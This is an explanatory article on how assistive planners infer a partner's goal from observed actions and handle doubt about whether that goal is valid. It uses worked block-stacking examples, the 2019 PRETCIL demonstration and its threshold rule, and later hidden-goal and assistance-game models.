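# Uncertainty about whether an inferred goal is valid

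## What it means for an inferred goal to be invalid

Goal recognition is the task of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from its observed actions. Much of the interest in it comes from assistive systems. For example, a kitchen robot that can tell whether a cook is making soup or dessert can fetch the right pan before being asked. Such an assistant watches a partner (the person or agent it serves), infers the partner's goal, and plans its own actions to further that goal. If it infers the wrong goal, its actions lead to the wrong result even when its planning is flawless.

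Research on automated planning has long had ways to represent what a planner does not know about the world. *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning* (Alnazer, Georgievski and Aiello, 2022) places that uncertainty in the initial state and the effects of actions, while the objective comes from the user. Freedman, Fung and colleagues built an assistant that had to infer its objective, described in *Responsive Planning and Recognition for Closed-Loop Interaction* (2019). They reported that they knew of no planning algorithm that considered uncertainty about "the goal's validity". Their assistant played a game with a person in which the two stack lettered blocks to spell a word. The examples below come from a small version of that game.

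### The goal as an input

*Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) uses a standard definition of a planning problem. Such a problem has a set of facts that can be true or false, an initial situation, a set of actions (each with its preconditions and the facts it makes true or false), and a goal, which is a set of facts that must hold at the end. A state assigns true or false to every fact. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial situation to a state where the goal holds, and an optimal plan is one with the least cost.

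Suppose six blocks are stacked in pairs on a table, with E on D, A on T, and R on B. A player can pick up any block with nothing on it and put it on the table or on another clear block. Each pick-up and each put-down costs 1, and words read from top to bottom. To spell BED, the player picks up R, puts it on the table, picks up B and puts it on E, at a cost of 4.

That plan works only if actions never fail. A Markov decision process gives each action a probability for every state that might follow it. Say the assistant's gripper lets a block slip onto the table one time in five when it tries to stack it. The planner then looks for the action in each state that minimises the expected cost V of getting to the goal:

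V(s) = min over a of [ c(a, s) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ], with V(s) = 0 at every goal state

With B in the gripper and only the last move left, V = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + V), because picking B up again after a slip takes one more action. So V is 1.5 instead of 1.

A partially observable Markov decision process adds uncertainty about the state. The camera image may not show clearly whether a block at the far end of the table is B or R, so the planner starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. If the camera reads letters correctly nine times in ten, a reading of "B" raises the probability of B to 0.9. The planner can then weigh the drawbacks of a second look against those of fetching the wrong block.

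In both models somebody has to supply the goal. Ramírez and Geffner (2011), in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, give the formal definitions, and the set of goal states is one of the listed ingredients each time, next to the actions and the costs. It enters the equation above through the condition that V is zero at a goal state. Put RED there instead of BED and the equation returns the best way to build RED; nothing in the computation bears on which word was the right one to put in. The partially observable version also stipulates that goal states are fully observable, so the agent can always tell that it has arrived. An assistant that has mistaken BED for RED gets that same confirmation when it finishes RED. (Other models make the goal itself a hidden part of the state, with a probability for each goal.)

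### From actions to a goal

An assistant that does not know the word starts from a list of candidate goals and a prior probability P(G) for each of them. After it has observed some actions O, it applies Bayes' rule:

P(G | O) = α · P(O | G) · P(G)

The constant α makes the results, which are the assistant's belief, add up to 1 over the list. Nearly all the difficulty is in specifying P(O | G), the observation model, which gives the probability of these actions if the partner were pursuing G.

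Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method gets that number out of an ordinary planner. For each candidate the planner finds two costs. The first, c(G, O), is the cost of the cheapest plan for G that contains the observed actions in their order, possibly with others in between. The second, c(G, not O), is the cost of the cheapest plan for G that does not contain them. Then

Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

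P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · Δ(G, O)))

A negative Δ means that a partner who wanted G would have lost something by acting differently, which counts in favour of G. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) likens this comparison to the but-for test of causality, in which treating G as the cause of the actions calls for evidence that they would not have happened without it. The rationality coefficient β sets how closely the partner is assumed to follow the best course of action for their goal. A wasted move hardly counts against a goal when β is near zero and nearly rules it out when β is high.

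*Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) points out that the cost-based approach assumes a rational agent, so that near-optimal behaviour counts as evidence of the goal. Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 version was much stricter, keeping only goals for which some optimal plan fitted the observations, so a single wasted step could eliminate the true goal. Their 2010 formula is less strict, but it is an approximation because it compares only the best plan that fits the observations with the best plan that does not, and ignores how many plans there are of each kind. If a goal has four plans of equal cost and one fits the observations, the formula gives even odds, whereas counting the plans would give three to one against.

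Now take the blocks as they stand, with three candidate words, BED, RAT and RED, equally probable at the start. The partner picks up R and puts it on A. With β set to 1:

| Word | Cheapest plan that fits | Cheapest plan that does not | Δ | P(O given G) | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAT | 2 | none | −∞ | 1 | 0.62 |
| BED | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| RED | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Every plan for RAT has to put R on A, so every plan for RAT fits. A partner who wants BED has to move R off B but can put it on A or on the table in the same number of actions. For RED, putting R on A wastes two actions, since R has to come off A before it can go on E.

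### Six ways for the goal to be wrong

An inferred goal is valid if the partner has it now, the evidence supports it, it is achievable, and it serves what the partner wants. It can be invalid in at least six ways. This classification is the reference's own. The closest work in the literature is Masters and Vered's *What's the Context?* (2021), which catalogues twenty assumptions in goal recognition research but sorts them by what a modeller takes for granted rather than by what is wrong with the resulting goal.

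**The belief favours the wrong candidate.** Suppose that the partner in the table above wants BED. They have made no mistake, because R had to go somewhere and A was as good a place as any. The belief still favours RAT by two to one, and no choice of β changes that ratio, because a Δ of zero gives 0.5 whatever β is. Ramírez and Geffner noticed this possibility and thought it entirely reasonable, since RAT predicts the observed move better. When the partner then picks up B, the order reverses, and the belief becomes 0.61 for BED, 0.33 for RAT and 0.06 for RED. An assistant that had committed to RAT one turn earlier would have concluded that the word was already spelled and the game was over.

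A partner who acts inefficiently can keep the wrong candidate goal ranked first for much longer. In one of Ramírez and Geffner's examples, an agent takes a roundabout path across a grid towards one of six destinations. Two other groups of destinations rank highest in turn, and the one the agent finally reaches becomes the clear favourite only around the eleventh step. Computational shortcuts can also make the inference less accurate. In their 2010 tests on a block-stacking task with 20 possible words, the true word was always among the top-ranked with an optimal planner, although six words on average tied for first when only a tenth of the actions were visible. With a fast planner that stopped at the first plan it found, the true word was among the top-ranked in only 73% of problems, even when every action was visible.

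More recent methods still make this error. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested several recognisers on block-stacking problems with about 20 candidate goals each. One established method scores each goal by how many of its unavoidable actions have already occurred. With half the actions visible, its top-ranked set contained the true goal in 63% of problems. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model when they ran the tests, scored 46% with half the actions visible and 77% with the complete plan. The true goal was always among the candidates and no observation was false, so this is the only one of the six kinds of error that can explain a miss.

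The observation model may also be wrong about the partner's habits. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes someone who always walks to the grocery through a park to the north. When this person sets off east one morning, a recogniser that assumes people take shortest paths assigns similar probabilities to the grocery and the workplace, but anyone who knew about the park would think the workplace more likely.

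**The true goal is not on the list.** This case is harder to detect from within the method, because the usual definition of the problem assumes that the partner's true goal is one of the candidates. This is the closed-set assumption. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) defines the set of possible goals as one that includes the correct hidden goal, and Gusmão and colleagues' 2026 definition does the same. In *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024), Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that their definition "bakes" the assumption in. Elhadad and colleagues still call this the standard formulation in much of the field, and they leave goals outside the list to future work.

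Suppose the partner wants BAT, but the candidates are still BED, RAT and RED. The partner picks up R, puts it on the table and picks up B. The belief in BED is now 0.84. The partner then puts B on A, which completes BAT. This move fits BED badly and lowers its likelihood from 0.5 to 0.12, yet the belief in BED rises slightly, to 0.85. BED keeps its lead because the other likelihoods were already low and also fall, RED's from 0.05 to 0.02 and RAT's from 0.05 to 0.002. The collapse in all three likelihoods would be a useful warning, but scaling them with α so that they add to 1 removes it.

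**The goal's conditions contradict each other or can't be achieved.** A single word from the list seldom has this defect, unless it needs a missing letter, as REED does when there is only one E on the table. Meneguzzi and colleagues exclude a candidate from the solution by giving it an infinite cost when no plan for it exists. Contradictions can arise when an assistant builds a working goal, the goal it sets itself based on its belief, from parts of several candidates. If it is unsure whether the word is BED or RED, it might try to put E on D, B on E and R on E, but only one block fits on top of E. Freedman and colleagues' assistant had this problem with "mother" and "father", which need different letters on top of the same T. A sound planner will reveal a contradictory goal by finding no plan for it, but the other five defects still leave the planner with a problem it can solve.

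**The evidence came from something other than pursuit of the goal.** The partner lifts R to wipe the table underneath, or the camera reports a move that never took place. Masters and Vered want researchers to distinguish such false observations from real but inefficient behaviour, because a system built to tolerate one may fail on the other. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) calls observed actions "exogenous" if the supposed goal does not explain them, whether they come from noise or from behaviour irrelevant to the goal. In its example, a cook making soup picks up a plate, then goes back to the soup. A recogniser that must explain every action will reject soup as the goal, while the paper's recogniser only lowers its probability.

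An assistant's own moves are a less obvious source of such evidence. If the assistant puts R on A and logs the move along with the partner's, it has created its own evidence for RAT. The partner may want RAT, in which case the inferred goal is correct by luck. It still fails the definition of a valid goal, because the same procedure will produce the same confidence when the partner wants something else.

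**The partner has changed their mind.** According to Masters and Vered, goal recognition assumes by default that the goal doesn't change. They found that the attempt to relax this assumption, which goes back to 2005, had gained little following by 2021, and they offered an actor that changes its mind as an example for future work. In the block game, suppose the partner sets out to spell BED. They put R on the table and pick up B, then change their mind, put B down, pick up R again and place it on A, completing RAT. The formula treats all six actions as evidence about a single goal, so the detour through B counts against RAT exactly as much as the detour through A counts against BED (Δ = 4 for both). The resulting belief is 0.47 for each. If the formula used only the last two moves, starting from where the blocks then stood, RAT would be the clear leader.

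**The partner really has the goal, but it does not serve them.** Suppose the players get a card with the word to spell, BED, and the partner misreads it as RED. The partner works towards RED efficiently, the assistant infers RED, and they finish it quickly. By the field's measures this is a complete success, because a recogniser counts as correct when it names the goal that produced the actions. More observation of the same kind would only make the assistant surer of RED. Elhadad and colleagues ask that people be able to understand, contest or override the goals that a system infers for them. That is a sensible protection against the other errors, but a partner who has misread the card will confirm RED.

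## The 2019 demonstration in which an assistant acted on badly formed goals

The complaint about "the goal's validity" arose from a one-hour demonstration in July 2019, when Freedman and colleagues let people at a planning conference play the block game with their assistant. Each player announced a word before the first move, so everyone knew the player's goal except the assistant, which had to infer it. Conditions were otherwise favorable. The assistant had the list of possible words, and it registered every move correctly because the table was simulated. It still sometimes formed working goals that were impossible, empty or useless to the player.

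### Acting before the goal is known

The design started from a timing problem. In *Integration of Planning with Recognition for Responsive Interaction Using Classical Planners*, Freedman and Zilberstein (2017) pointed out that recognition methods had concentrated on identifying a task from a fairly long sequence of actions. By the time such a method identifies the task, it may be too late to work out a response. For example, when a player has stacked five of a word's six letters, the word is obvious, but the player has almost nothing left to do.

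They therefore wanted an assistant that could help while several goals were still possible. *Roles that Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition with Planning Can Play in Games* (Freedman and Zilberstein, 2018) summarises the method. A modified version of Ramírez and Geffner's recogniser predicted conditions that the partner's goal would need, and the assistant then treated those conditions as a planning problem for two agents.

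By 2019 this had grown into a framework called PRETCIL, short for "Planning and Recognition Together Close the Interaction Loop". Each pass around the loop begins when the player moves a block. The assistant adds the move to its observations and updates its belief over the candidate words, using the cost comparison described earlier. From this belief it forms a working goal, which need not be a whole word. It gives the goal to a planner, which returns a joint plan in which the assistant and the player alternate turns until the goal is achieved. The assistant then takes its next turn in the plan. If the player responds with the move the plan assigned to them, the assistant continues with the plan. Otherwise, its guess may have been wrong, so it reassesses the candidates with the new move included.

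Other assistants of the period restricted the interaction more. Freedman and Zilberstein's 2018 paper describes one by Levine and Williams for factory work, where the designers know the worker's possible sequences of actions in advance. When the worker picks up a screwdriver, the robot can supply the screw. Geib and colleagues built another that infers a person's task and asks permission before taking over part of it. Freedman and colleagues decided against asking because PRETCIL repeats its loop indefinitely, and they thought frequent negotiation would demand too much of the player's attention. The player therefore had no chance to reject a bad working goal before the assistant acted on it.

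The only remaining check compared the player's next move with the plan, which is a weak test of the goal. Suppose the player wants FATHER while the assistant is planning towards MOTHER. Both words end in THER, so when the player puts H on E, the move matches the plan and the assistant treats the interaction as going smoothly. The check can also make the assistant doubt a correct goal, because a player who wants MOTHER may clear some blocks out of the way in a different order from the one in the plan. Freedman and colleagues recognised part of this difficulty. Several joint plans may lead to the same working goal, and they asked which of them should count when the assistant judges whether things are "going according to plan".

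### The necessities rule

A word in the game amounts to a set of conditions. MOTHER requires M on O, O on T, T on H, H on E, and E on R. The assistant can be useful without settling on a word, because it can work on conditions that the likely words share. For each condition it adds up its belief in all the candidates that require that condition. The condition enters the working goal if the total reaches a threshold τ, a number between 0 and 1:

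Σ P(G | O) ≥ τ, summed over the candidates G that require the condition

Freedman and Zilberstein call the conditions that pass "necessities", an idea that goes back to their 2017 paper. The name is a little strong, because with τ at 0.5 a condition can pass when there is an even chance that the partner doesn't need it.

Freedman and colleagues mention a case in which MOTHER and FATHER together hold 0.8 of the belief. Say that MOTHER has 0.45 and FATHER 0.35, and that the remaining 0.20 belongs to words that share none of their conditions. Each of the three conditions in THER then has a total of 0.80. The two that only MOTHER requires have 0.45 each, and the two that only FATHER requires have 0.35. The same belief produces very different working goals as τ changes:

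| τ | Conditions in the working goal | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | None | Passes its turn |
| 0.5 | T on H, H on E, E on R | Works on THER |
| 0.4 | The same, plus O on T and M on O | Works on MOTHER |
| 0.3 | The same, plus A on T and F on A | Finds no plan and passes its turn |

At a setting of 0.5, the rule does what its designers intended. At 0.4, the assistant acts on the guess that the word is MOTHER, although it considers that less than 50% likely, and if the player wants FATHER, someone will have to remove M and O. At 0.3, the working goal requires both O and A to be directly on top of T, where only one block fits. At 0.9, the assistant does nothing about three conditions that it considers 80% likely to be wanted. The settings of 0.9 and 0.3 look identical to the player, because the assistant does nothing in either case.

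A τ above 0.5 prevents contradictions between two conditions that exclude each other, but not necessarily all contradictions. No achievable word requires both conditions, so no candidate counts toward both totals. The two totals therefore can't add up to more than 1, and both can reach τ only if τ is 0.5 or less.

The guarantee fails when it takes three conditions to make a contradiction. Suppose the candidates are EAT, TEA and ATE, each with a belief of one third, and there is one block for each letter. The conditions E on A, A on T and T on E are each required by two of the three words. Each condition therefore has a total of about 0.67, so with τ at 0.6 all three enter the working goal, and the assistant now wants a circular stack. The rule scores each condition separately and does not check whether any candidate contains all the selected conditions.

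A higher threshold can make the assistant less helpful when the likely goals are compatible. In the small game, after the partner's first move of R onto A, the assistant's belief was 0.62 in RAT, 0.31 in BED and 0.07 in RED. With τ at 0.5, the working goal is R on A and A on T. Both already hold, so the assistant does nothing, and a partner who wants BED gets no help. With τ at 0.3, B on E also qualifies, so the assistant puts B on E, which finishes BED without disturbing RAT. The lower threshold works here because RAT and BED don't compete for the same place, whereas MOTHER and FATHER do. No single value suits both games, and the rule ignores how much effort it would take to remove a wrongly placed block.

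### What happened when people played

Freedman and colleagues set τ by hand at the start of a session, along with the head start, which was the number of turns the player took before the assistant began to respond. They had found that an assistant with no head start had too little information. After one or two moves, its belief could be nearly uniform over every word that used those moves. Sometimes the belief was spread over so many words that no condition reached τ. At other times it was concentrated on a few words with little in common, and conditions specific to one word entered the working goal.

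Some of those working goals were contradictory. Others were consistent but mostly wrong, and these led the assistant to make moves that didn't make sense to the players. One more observation would often have eliminated the words that caused these problems, which is why the designers added the head start. When the head start was too long, the players had got so far by themselves that they found the assistant's help less useful, which was the same timing problem as in 2017. The designers could choose how long the assistant waited, but the assistant couldn't tell when it had seen enough.

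The most damaging failure came from the assistant being programmed to pass when it had no plan. Suppose it has picked up A because FATHER looked likely. The player then makes an unexpected move, the next working goal contains a contradiction, and the planner returns nothing. The assistant passes while still holding A. If the player's word needs A, the player can't finish as long as the assistant keeps passing, because it never puts A down. A few demonstrations failed in this way.

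Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that some of these players may have been trying to confuse the assistant with odd moves. They also note that a default goal of holding no blocks would at least have let the player complete the word alone. They suggest that the planner could instead achieve as much of a contradictory goal as possible. In the MOTHER and FATHER case, only O on T and A on T conflict, so such a planner would drop one of them and achieve the other six conditions. If it drops A on T, the result is MOTHER, with F on A in a separate stack. If it drops O on T, the result is FATHER, with M on O in a separate stack. Either choice would let the assistant act, but both achieve six conditions, so counting conditions would not favor the likelier word.

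Holding a needed block is worse than doing nothing, and a measure that Freedman and Zilberstein introduced in 2017 shows by how much. *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Freedman, Levine and colleagues, builds on that measure and defines an assistant's helpfulness as the cost of the task for the person alone minus its cost for the two together. An assistant that passes on every turn leaves the cost unchanged and scores 0. An assistant that makes the task impossible raises the cost for the two together to infinity and scores minus infinity. The paper gives the example of a monkey who has taken a block that a robot needs to spell HELP. The 2019 assistant was in the monkey's position when it passed its turns while holding A.

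Players also changed their behaviour to suit the assistant. Some treated the demonstration as a puzzle and picked moves that they thought the recognition algorithm would interpret correctly. The observation model assumes that a partner acts as efficiently as possible towards the goal, but these players acted partly to signal to the assistant. Their cooperation may have made the assistant look better than it would have with people who knew nothing about recognition algorithms. Freedman and colleagues wondered whether closed-loop interaction, in which the system is supposed to adapt to natural behaviour, still has a point if people adapt to the system instead.

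The joint plan also caused confusion. It sometimes had the player act in an odd order or make moves that the player had no reason to make, and the assistant's moves looked strange to anyone who didn't know the player's part of the plan. One player who read the expected moves in the debugging output said they would have been a useful explanation. Freedman and colleagues were wary of showing them to everyone because people might feel obliged to follow the plan.

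Bad working goals also had effects that lasted beyond a single turn. The assistant recorded its own moves as observations, next to the player's, because they changed the table and the recogniser had to account for the changes somehow. When a working goal was poor, the moves it led to were sometimes mistaken, and those moves then threw off the recognition that was supposed to correct the mistake. One could treat the assistant's moves as noise, and the paper grants that this might work in practice. But its objection is a fair one: these moves have a purpose, and they influence what the player does next. (How to separate them from the evidence properly is a problem in its own right.)

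All of this comes from informal observation of about fifteen conference attendees, who watched or played during the hour. Freedman and colleagues had ethical approval for experiments with human subjects, but this wasn't one, and they reported only general impressions and feedback to avoid identifying anyone. They don't give the number of games, the share that failed, or the values of τ and the head start in the games that went wrong. Such observations can show that a failure is possible, and the held block is convincing without statistics because anyone can follow the steps that lead to it. They can't show how common any of the failures were, or whether people outside a planning conference would run into the same ones.

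### Which goal the complaint concerns

In the game, the partner's goal was a word that the player had announced, and the assistant had a separate working goal. Freedman and colleagues describe the assistant's standing purpose as "to help the user with their own goal". This is too abstract for a planner, so the assistant had nothing definite to pursue until it had computed a working goal.

The assistant's belief about what the player wants can be right while its working goal is wrong, and vice versa. With τ at 0.3 in the MOTHER and FATHER example, the working goal is impossible even if the player wants one of the two words and the assistant considers both likely. With τ at 0.5, the working goal of THER is right even if the player wants FATHER and the assistant thinks MOTHER more likely.

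The sentence about validity is most naturally read as a criticism of the working goal, which the paper calls an "intermediate goal". The paper doesn't define "validity", and out of context the phrase could equally refer to a wrong guess about the player's word. But the sentence is about planning algorithms, which in this system receive only the working goal, and it appears in a passage about information the algorithms leave unused. The next paragraph attributes disrupted recognition to "poorly chosen intermediate goals", and the one after that discusses how to handle "useless goals".

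On this reading, the complaint is that information gets lost between the recogniser and the planner. The necessities rule turns the recogniser's probabilities into a plain list of conditions, all of which the planner treats as equally required. With τ at 0.4, the list includes both T on H, which has a probability of 0.80, and O on T, which has 0.45. Without those probabilities, the planner has no basis for prioritising the more probable condition or dropping the less probable one when they conflict. If it reports that no plan exists, the assistant can't tell whether the player wants something impossible or whether its own rule has combined two sensible words into a nonsensical goal.

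The demonstration seems to have prompted the complaint. A two-page abstract that Freedman and colleagues wrote before the conference describes the same loop and the same necessities, but contains no threshold, head start or doubts about the goal. Two pages leave little room for doubts, so their absence proves nothing by itself. Freedman and colleagues even wrote in the abstract that different intents are rarely mutually exclusive, so an assistant can usually work on the tasks they share. In the demonstration, however, MOTHER and FATHER were mutually exclusive at exactly one block, which was enough to leave the assistant without a plan.

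### Later work by the same group

Freedman's dissertation, *Integrating Recognition and Decision Making to Close the Interaction Loop* (2020), presents PRETCIL as a first step that raises new questions. He was blunter in the abstract of a later talk, listed by the University of Aberdeen as *Towards Closed-Loop Interactive Autonomous Systems*, where he wrote that the framework had worked mathematically and in computational evaluation, but "things went wrong when people interacted with an implementation".

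In their 2020 paper on helpfulness, by contrast, Freedman and colleagues ran PRETCIL with a simulated partner, because the pandemic ruled out experiments with people. They used a kitchen version of the block game, in which the players stack ingredients instead of letters. The partner set out to make a blueberry pie, one of six possible dishes, which would have taken ten steps alone. The assistant watched for two steps, identified the pie and joined in, and the pair finished in six steps altogether. Two agents with a shared plan from the start would also have needed six, so watching first did not slow the pair down in this run. But the simulated partner chose its actions with an optimal search algorithm, so its behaviour matched the recogniser's assumptions about people. It did not test the assistant or treat the exercise as a puzzle.

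The same paper reports simulations of the choice between acting early and waiting, using a different system, RIKER, from Levine's 2019 dissertation. RIKER limits the probability that the team will fail at its task, rather than setting a threshold on conditions. In 2,100 simulated breakfasts, with the partner equally likely to want oatmeal, cereal or waffles, the assistant's average helpfulness fell as the limit became stricter, because a cautious assistant tends to wait until it is sure. A bolder assistant helped more when it guessed correctly, but was also more likely to start on the wrong breakfast and fail. The scoring somewhat favoured bolder settings, because a run ended at the point of failure and kept the helpfulness earned up to then. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that letting such runs continue might have lowered the scores. A limit on failure is still easier to justify than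 a hand-picked τ, because it refers to something the partner cares about.

Freedman (2022), in *AI-HRI Brings New Dimensions to Human-Aware Design for Human-Aware AI*, recommends involving people throughout development to find problems like those of 2019 sooner. He cites the 2019 demonstration as a case where involving people revealed new research problems. He proposes a variant of the Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person operates a robot that the participant believes is autonomous. In his variant, the unfinished AI system advises or instructs the hidden operator, who gives up some control to it. If the operator were holding block A and the system had no move to suggest, the operator would probably put the block down, and the designers would learn that their assistant needed a default goal. Freedman also raises the awkward question of whether an operator should follow an instruction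 that is plainly a mistake.

None of these proposals makes the planner itself account for uncertainty about its goal. The 2020 paper comes closest when it defines expected helpfulness, an average over the plans the team might be following, weighted by their probabilities given the observations. This average reflects uncertainty about what the partner wants. But when the paper describes how an assistant might use helpfulness to guide its search for a plan, it replaces the partner's true goal in the formula with a single set of inferred conditions, Ĝ, and the search treats Ĝ as correct.

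## Planning with the goal as a hidden part of the state

The strongest reply to the 2019 complaint is that planners could already reason about an uncertain goal if someone wrote the goal into the state. If the partner's word is a part of the state that the assistant can't observe, a partially observable Markov decision process can handle uncertainty about the word just as it handles uncertainty about a distant block. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues proposed this kind of assistant in 2007 in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*.

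### A state that includes the partner's word

The journal version, by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) under the same title, defines a hidden-goal Markov decision process. Its state is a pair (s, g), where s is the arrangement of the blocks and g is the partner's word. The partner picks g from a finite set at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end. The assistant sees s and every action the partner takes, but never g. The observation model is the partner's policy π(a | s, g), the probability that a partner who wants g takes action a in state s. This policy need not be optimal. Fern and colleagues start with an estimate of the policy that favours efficient actions, and the assistant revises that estimate as it learns the partner's habits.

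After the partner takes action a, the belief in each goal changes from b(g) to

b′(g) = b(g) · π(a | s, g) / Σ b(h) · π(a | s, h), summed over every candidate h

Suppose the candidates in the small game are BED and RED, each with probability 0.5. The partner has picked up R and now puts it on the table. Say a partner who wants BED would do this with probability 0.8, and one who wants RED with probability 0.2. Multiplying these by the 0.5 priors gives 0.40 and 0.10, which normalize to a belief of 0.80 in BED and 0.20 in RED.

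To choose its own move, the assistant works out what each option would cost under each goal and averages the results:

Q(s, b, a) = Σ b(g) · Q_g(s, a)

Here Q_g(s, a) is the expected cost of taking action a in state s if the goal is g. One of the approximations that Fern and colleagues use is to assume that the assistant makes a single move and the partner then finishes alone. In the example, B and R are now both on the table and E is still on D. The following table counts the actions left for the partner, treating the assistant's pick-up and put-down as one move:

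| Assistant's move | If the word is BED | If the word is RED | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Put B on E | 0 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Put R on E | 4 | 0 | 3.2 |

The assistant therefore puts B on E. If undoing a misplaced block took eight actions instead of two, putting B on E would also average 2.0, and the assistant would have no reason to prefer it to passing.

This way of scoring moves avoids several of the failures from the demonstration. The planner evaluates each word separately, so it never has to satisfy a mixture of MOTHER and FATHER. Nobody has to set the threshold τ by hand, because the cost of a mistake determines how sure the assistant must be before it acts. An assistant holding A would also have a reason to put it down, since keeping it raises the cost of every candidate word that needs an A. A word that nobody can build, like REED with only one E, could still make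 every option look equally bad, because its cost is infinite. Ending each episode after a fixed number of steps, as Fern and colleagues do, solves this, because the impossible word then adds the same amount to every option.

### The cost of an exact solution

The average is a shortcut. It assumes that all doubt about the goal will disappear after the next move, so the assistant never sees any value in asking a question or waiting for a revealing action. An exact solution has to plan over beliefs as well as states:

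V(s, b) = min over a of [ C(s, b, a) + Σ P(s′, o | s, b, a) · V(s′, b′) ]

C is the expected immediate cost, o is the partner's next action, and b′ is the belief after seeing that action. Each possible action can lead to a different belief, which needs its own plan. With five options for each player, there are about 244 million possible sequences over six rounds.

Nobody is likely to find a fast method that works in every case. Fern and colleagues proved that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, even when the effect of every action is certain. Every known algorithm for PSPACE-complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case. But the proof uses unusual cases, in which the partner acts at random and reveals almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help, and partners in ordinary tasks usually reveal more.

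The paper also considers an assistant that can only make offers its partner can ignore without losing anything, such as opening a door or suggesting a folder. The assistant always makes the offer that suits the largest share of the goals still consistent with the partner's behaviour, weighted by prior probability. Each rejected offer then removes at least half of the remaining probability. If the true goal had prior probability P(g), the partner rejects at most log₂(1/P(g)) offers, or four if there are sixteen equally likely goals.

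The bound also shows what happens when the prior is wrong. If the partner's goals follow a distribution P but the assistant assumes P′, the expected number of rejected offers is at most

H(P) + D(P ‖ P′), where D(P ‖ P′) = Σ P(g) · log₂(P(g) / P′(g))

H(P) is the entropy of P, which measures how unpredictable the goal is. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly P′ approximates P. A moderately wrong prior adds a few rejections. But if the partner sometimes wants a goal that the assistant left off its list, P′ is zero for that goal, which makes D infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee.

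In user tests reported in 2014, twelve graduate students moved around a grid to collect wood, food or gold while the assistant opened doors ahead of them. It cut the students' door-opening and other actions by more than half. An assistant that knew the goal cut them by 78%, and one that opened doors at random cut them by 25%. The system assigned every goal from its own list, so the tests could not show how the assistant would perform with an unlisted goal. Fern and colleagues called relaxing the assumption that every goal is listed "more problematic", because an assistant can observe states and actions but never goals. They argued that an incomplete list can still be useful. This is plausible for offers that the partner can ignore, but less so for blocks that the partner has to remove.

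Later assistants also treated the world as visible and the goal as hidden. *NOPA* (2023) adds a probability that the goal changes between steps, to allow for a partner who changes their mind.

### The partner as a second player

In the hidden-goal model the partner's policy is fixed, and the assistant plans around it as it would around any other feature of the environment. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the partner a player with choices of their own. Their model, which later papers call an assistance game, consists of

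⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of world states, A^H and A^R are the actions open to the human and the assistant, and T gives the probability of each next state after a pair of actions. Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, and only the human observes the true one, θ. Both players receive the reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ). Both also know P₀, the prior over the starting state and θ. The factor γ discounts later rewards. The aim is to find the pair of policies that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. The hidden-goal model is the special case in which θ specifies a goal state and the human's policy is fixed.

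Making the human a player matters because the human can then choose actions to inform the assistant. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two items in any mix of paperclips and staples, after which the assistant makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose all values of θ from 0 to 1 are equally likely beforehand, and the true value is 0.52. A human who acts as if alone makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The assistant learns only that θ is above 0.5, uses the average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the two have coordinated their policies, the human can make one of each instead, worth 1.00, to show that the preference is nearly even. The assistant then makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is a gain of 3.2 against the 0.04 lost on the human's own two items.

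Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that one can turn the game into a partially observable Markov decision process for a single planner, with |S| · |Θ| hidden states. An optimal assistant then needs only the current state and its belief about θ. This is exponentially easier than the general problem of coordinating two players with private information, but it is still hard, because at each step the planner must choose a rule that gives the human's move for every possible θ. With 20 words and five available moves, there are 5²⁰ such rules, or about 95 trillion.

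In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) avoided that calculation by fixing a model of the human beforehand. This turns the game back into a hidden-goal problem, which they solved approximately by averaging costs over goals. Their assistant also uses what the human says to update its belief about the goal. If the human asks for "the red key" and there are several, the assistant can use the inferred goal to decide which one to fetch.

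### Planning towards a distribution of goal states

Robotics has another way to represent a doubtful goal. A robot that has to catch a moving object can only estimate where the object will be, so Conkey and Hermans (2020), in *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions*, replace the set of goal states with a probability distribution p_g(x). This gives the robot's belief that state x satisfies the goal. A single target point and a region of equally acceptable points are both special cases. The robot chooses its actions u to minimise

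L(q(x_T), p_g(x_T)) + E[ Σ c_t(x_t, u_t) ]

The first term measures how far the predicted distribution of the final state, q, is from the goal distribution. The second is the expected cost along the way. In one experiment, the robot pursued a moving target and revised its goal distribution with each new observation. In another, a robot arm planned a grasp from a mixture of possible hand positions, some of them out of reach, without first having to check which ones it could reach.

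When a partner's goal is uncertain, the policy that best matches the goal distribution may not be the most helpful one, so a designer who wants to help has to choose the loss carefully. Suppose that p_g puts 0.8 on BED and 0.2 on RED. If L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a policy that built BED 80% of the time and RED 20% of the time would have a perfect score of zero. But it would build the partner's word only 68% of the time, while a policy that always built BED would do so 80% of the time. Conkey and Hermans also use cross-entropy as a loss. If that means averaging −log p_g over the predicted final states, always building BED gets the better score.

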